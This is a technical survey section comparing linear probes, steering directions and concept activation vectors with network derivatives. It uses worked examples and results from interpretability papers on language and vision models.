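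## Trained linear probes and what they show about local behaviour

Donnelly and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with linear probes. Both score an activation by multiplying it by fixed numbers, which are averages of the network's derivatives in the lens and come from labelled examples in a probe.

To train a probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true, a researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs and records an activation h for each. The probe estimates the probability of "yes" as

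p(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))]

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The layers after h play no part, so a probe's success is a fact about how labelled activations are arranged across a dataset. It is compatible with any differential at all, and the theorem therefore neither supports the use of probes nor undermines it.

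### Good predictors that the network ignores

Suppose a network computes f = x₁, where x₁ has variance 1, and a second activation x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise of variance 0.01. A probe on x₂ alone predicts x₁ with a correlation of 1/√1.01 = 0.995. Yet changing x₂ never changes the output, so the derivative of f with respect to x₂ is zero. Curvature doesn't cause this mismatch, since f is exactly linear.

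Giving the probe both activations does not always help. An ordinary least-squares probe would put all its weight on x₁, but researchers often penalize large weights. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are 0.50 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂.

A probe can also miss a feature to which the function is sensitive. Let f = x₁ + 100x₃, where x₃ is 0 on every input in the dataset. The derivative of f with respect to x₃ is 100, but the probe's weight on x₃ always multiplies zero, so the data don't determine that weight.

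*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such directions dormant and shows that they can make interventions misleading too. Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃, where h₁ and h₃ both equal the input and h₂ is always 0. When the input changes from 0 to 1, patching only the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ raises both by 0.5. The output rises by 1, just as it would from patching h₃, although no real input changes h₂. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a case from a language model in which patching one direction in an MLP layer lowered a logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole output changed it by 8%.

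### Control tasks and removal experiments

A probe may also succeed because it has memorised the labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They used activations from ELMo, an early language model, and drew the random labels from the same set of 45 used for parts of speech.

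| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe is much more selective, but 71.2% accuracy is still high for meaningless labels. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

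*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs from the real one in more than its randomness. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the probe does best by simply memorising each word's label. Even a perfect control task would test only the probe, not whether the network uses the information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information. They trained a linear classifier on activations from the language model BERT, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, compared with its 94% accuracy before any removal.

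| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
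| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage. Removing more directions always did more damage, so each result has to be compared with the effect of removing equally many random directions. This comparison gives good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, but only weak evidence that it uses grammatical relations, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the predictions whichever ones they are. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

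*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that this removal procedure is imprecise. In two of three tests, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. Two newer methods avoided this problem.

Removal tests whether the network uses a property, not whether one probe's direction affects the output. In the first example above, repeated removal would delete x₂ and then x₁. The output would change, even though the direction the probe on x₂ found has no effect on it.

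How well a probe can decode information from a token and how much that token affects the output can also differ within one network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers trained to count objects. Patching object tokens in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the last layers, probes could decode the count from the object tokens, but patching them had no effect, probably because attention had already moved the information to the token that produces the answer.

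### Probe directions and steering directions

A probe can give weight to an activation that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose a₁ = y + n and a₂ = n, where y is the concept and n is noise. The average activations with and without the concept differ only along a₁. But the best probe is a₁ − a₂, which cancels the noise and recovers y exactly.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between these two,

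w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number to choose. In the example, a tiny λ gives the direction (1, −1), a λ equal to the variance of the noise gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0), the mean difference.

One study tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights, choosing steering strengths so that every direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. However, in all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. The best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness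 and about the same effect as the mean difference for sentiment.

We cannot tell from the statistics of the activations which direction steers better, because that depends on the later layers. If the network outputs a₁, a step of length 1 along the mean difference changes the output by 1, and the same step along the probe direction changes it by 0.71. If the network instead cancels the noise by outputting a₁ − a₂, the changes are 1 and 1.41. The mean difference did well in these models, but it may not do well in others.

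A probe's weights also form a covector, which maps a step in activation space to a number. A steering vector is such a step, so adding the probe's weights to an activation assumes an inner product, just as treating a gradient as a direction does.

A probe can detect a distinction perfectly even when steering fails. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, questioned Gemma 2-2B about real and invented entities, asking, for example, for the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of entity perfectly. But steering along the difference between their average activations made the model invent more answers, so the mean difference can fail as a steering direction too.

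Galeone and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.12 between a direction that detects invented entities and one that produces refusals. They warn against using such cosines to predict whether steering will work. The cosine between two of their detection directions was only 0.11, which means that many different directions can detect the same thing.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with gradients. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively, then used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though about two would be expected by chance.

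Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the gradient changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. On held-out data, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 9%. Part of the gap may come from the probe's ranking, which ignored how active each feature was. Removing features chosen with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of the answers. Still, the gradient helped identify which of the probe's features mattered.

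Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use the Jacobian to explain why steering along a direction fails. They measure the total probability of words that express a concept. For a small step v, let Jv be the first-order change in the logits, and let r be 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The first-order change in the concept's probability is then

spread of Jv × spread of r × correlation between r and Jv

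with every word weighted by its current probability. The first factor is small if the later layers barely respond to the step. The second is small if the concept's words are very unlikely in this context, and the third is negative if the step favours the wrong words. In tests with real steering on four models, a low first factor reduced the effect by 84% and a low second factor by 95%, while a low third factor could reverse it.

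Probes had a smaller first factor than mean differences. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that the later layers respond to, detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. For the same concept, the locally best directions in two contexts usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2, so a single probe direction cannot match the gradient in every context.

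### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) combines a probe with a derivative. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to test, for example, whether stripes make a network more likely to classify an image as a zebra.

1. Record one layer's activations for pictures of striped things and for random pictures.
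2. Train a linear classifier to separate them. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v.
3. For each picture of a zebra, compute the derivative of the zebra logit along v, which is ∇f(h)·v.
4. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

They repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

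Kim and colleagues justify TCAV's linear classifier by citing work on "local linearity", including Alain and Bengio's probes. But those probes show how activations are arranged across a dataset, not how the network responds to small changes around one input. TCAV needs evidence that the classifier's vector v represents the concept, such as stripes, and separate evidence that the derivative along v predicts the effect of adding stripes. The theorem guarantees only that the derivative approximates the effect of sufficiently small steps along v.

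The concept vector may point the wrong way because the probe cancels noise. In the example with a₁ = y + n and a₂ = n, suppose the network outputs a₁ + 2a₂. The output rises along the mean difference (1, 0) but falls along the probe direction (1, −1), so the TCAV score is 1 for the mean difference and 0 for the probe. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Navigating Neural Space* on images with known concepts added, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the mean difference was closer to the true concept direction, while the probe separated the images better.

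Because the score counts only the signs of the derivatives, a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. If the derivatives are close to zero, a slightly different concept vector can also flip many of their signs at once. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) attributes the score's instability to this jump between positive and negative and replaces the jump with a smooth function.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) add in *Explaining Explainability* that a vector for "striped" may also encode "red", or may encode stripes on only one side of the picture. They show that concept vectors from different layers generally don't have the same effect. Two such vectors would have the same effect only if adding the earlier layer's vector changed the later layer's activation by the same amount for every input, which nonlinear layers rarely allow.

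One reported failure is less clear. *Cause and Effect* (2021) trained a network on captioned pictures in which no dog had the caption "cat". The derivative of the dog score along the "cat" caption direction was still positive for every picture tested, and the paper concludes that such derivatives are unreliable. But because the network was never trained on dogs with that caption, adding it could really raise the dog score. Adding the caption to pictures of dogs would be a better test.

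### How the response bends as steering grows

Steering can change a word's probability nonlinearly even if every logit changes linearly. Suppose three words have logits 0, α − 2 and 2α − 6, where α is the steering strength. The second word's probability is 0.12 at α = 0, 0.58 at α = 3 and 0.12 again at α = 6. It eventually falls because the third word's logit grows faster.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that, in a simplified model, most words follow such a curve and the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shape. Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched these results. The steering vectors were mean differences, but the softmax bends the response in the same way for a probe direction. At very large strengths, the final normalisation makes the output depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt.

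The loss on ordinary text grew roughly with the square of α near zero. In the simplified model, which fits its training data perfectly, the first-order estimate of this increase is exactly zero, so someone who relied on the derivative there would conclude that steering does not increase the loss.

Real models can respond very abruptly to changes along a direction. Galeone and colleagues found a single direction they could use both to detect and to control whether Gemma 2-2B wrapped its output in code formatting. The formatting always appeared when they applied the direction at strengths below 2.5 and never appeared at strengths above 3.5.

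*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports straighter curves. In Llama-3.1-8B, a line explained at least 90% of the variation in the response for all five moral themes tested. This supports summarising the response with a line over the tested range, but it is weak evidence about the derivative at zero. For example, a line explains 94% of the variation in α² for α between 0 and 1, even though the slope of α² at zero is 0. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a single slope did not fit its response curves, because the slope changed with the steering strength and the response reached a ceiling. It therefore compares the strengths needed to produce a given effect.

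### Linear representation and linear computation

Researchers often justify probes and steering with the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers only some. The weak version is hard to refute because a failure for one feature is little evidence about others.

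A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how one defines the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy for "black piece" and "white piece", but 99% for "my piece" and "your piece".

The strong version has several counterexamples. Language models arrange days and months in circles, and one recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, but directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

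The circles may be weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they appear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that they can arise when a network compresses many linear features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) rebuilds a circle of dates from twelve month features. Both papers support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the circle is a pattern of several linear features and "month" need not have a single direction.

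None of this determines whether the network's computation is locally linear. Local linearity concerns how the output depends on an activation h, whereas the linear representation hypothesis concerns how h depends on features. Under that hypothesis, h is roughly a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. A network could store two features along separate axes and then multiply them, so that probes read each feature perfectly even though the output is a curved function of h. The theoretical arguments for linear representation that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the last layer, where little computation remains.

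Conversely, a network could store months in a circle and read them out with a single matrix, which makes the computation exactly linear. A probe for any one month would work, because a straight line can separate one point on a circle from the others. Steering would work less well, because no single vector moves every month forward by one. If the twelve months are evenly spaced, the step from January to February is exactly opposite to the step from July to August.
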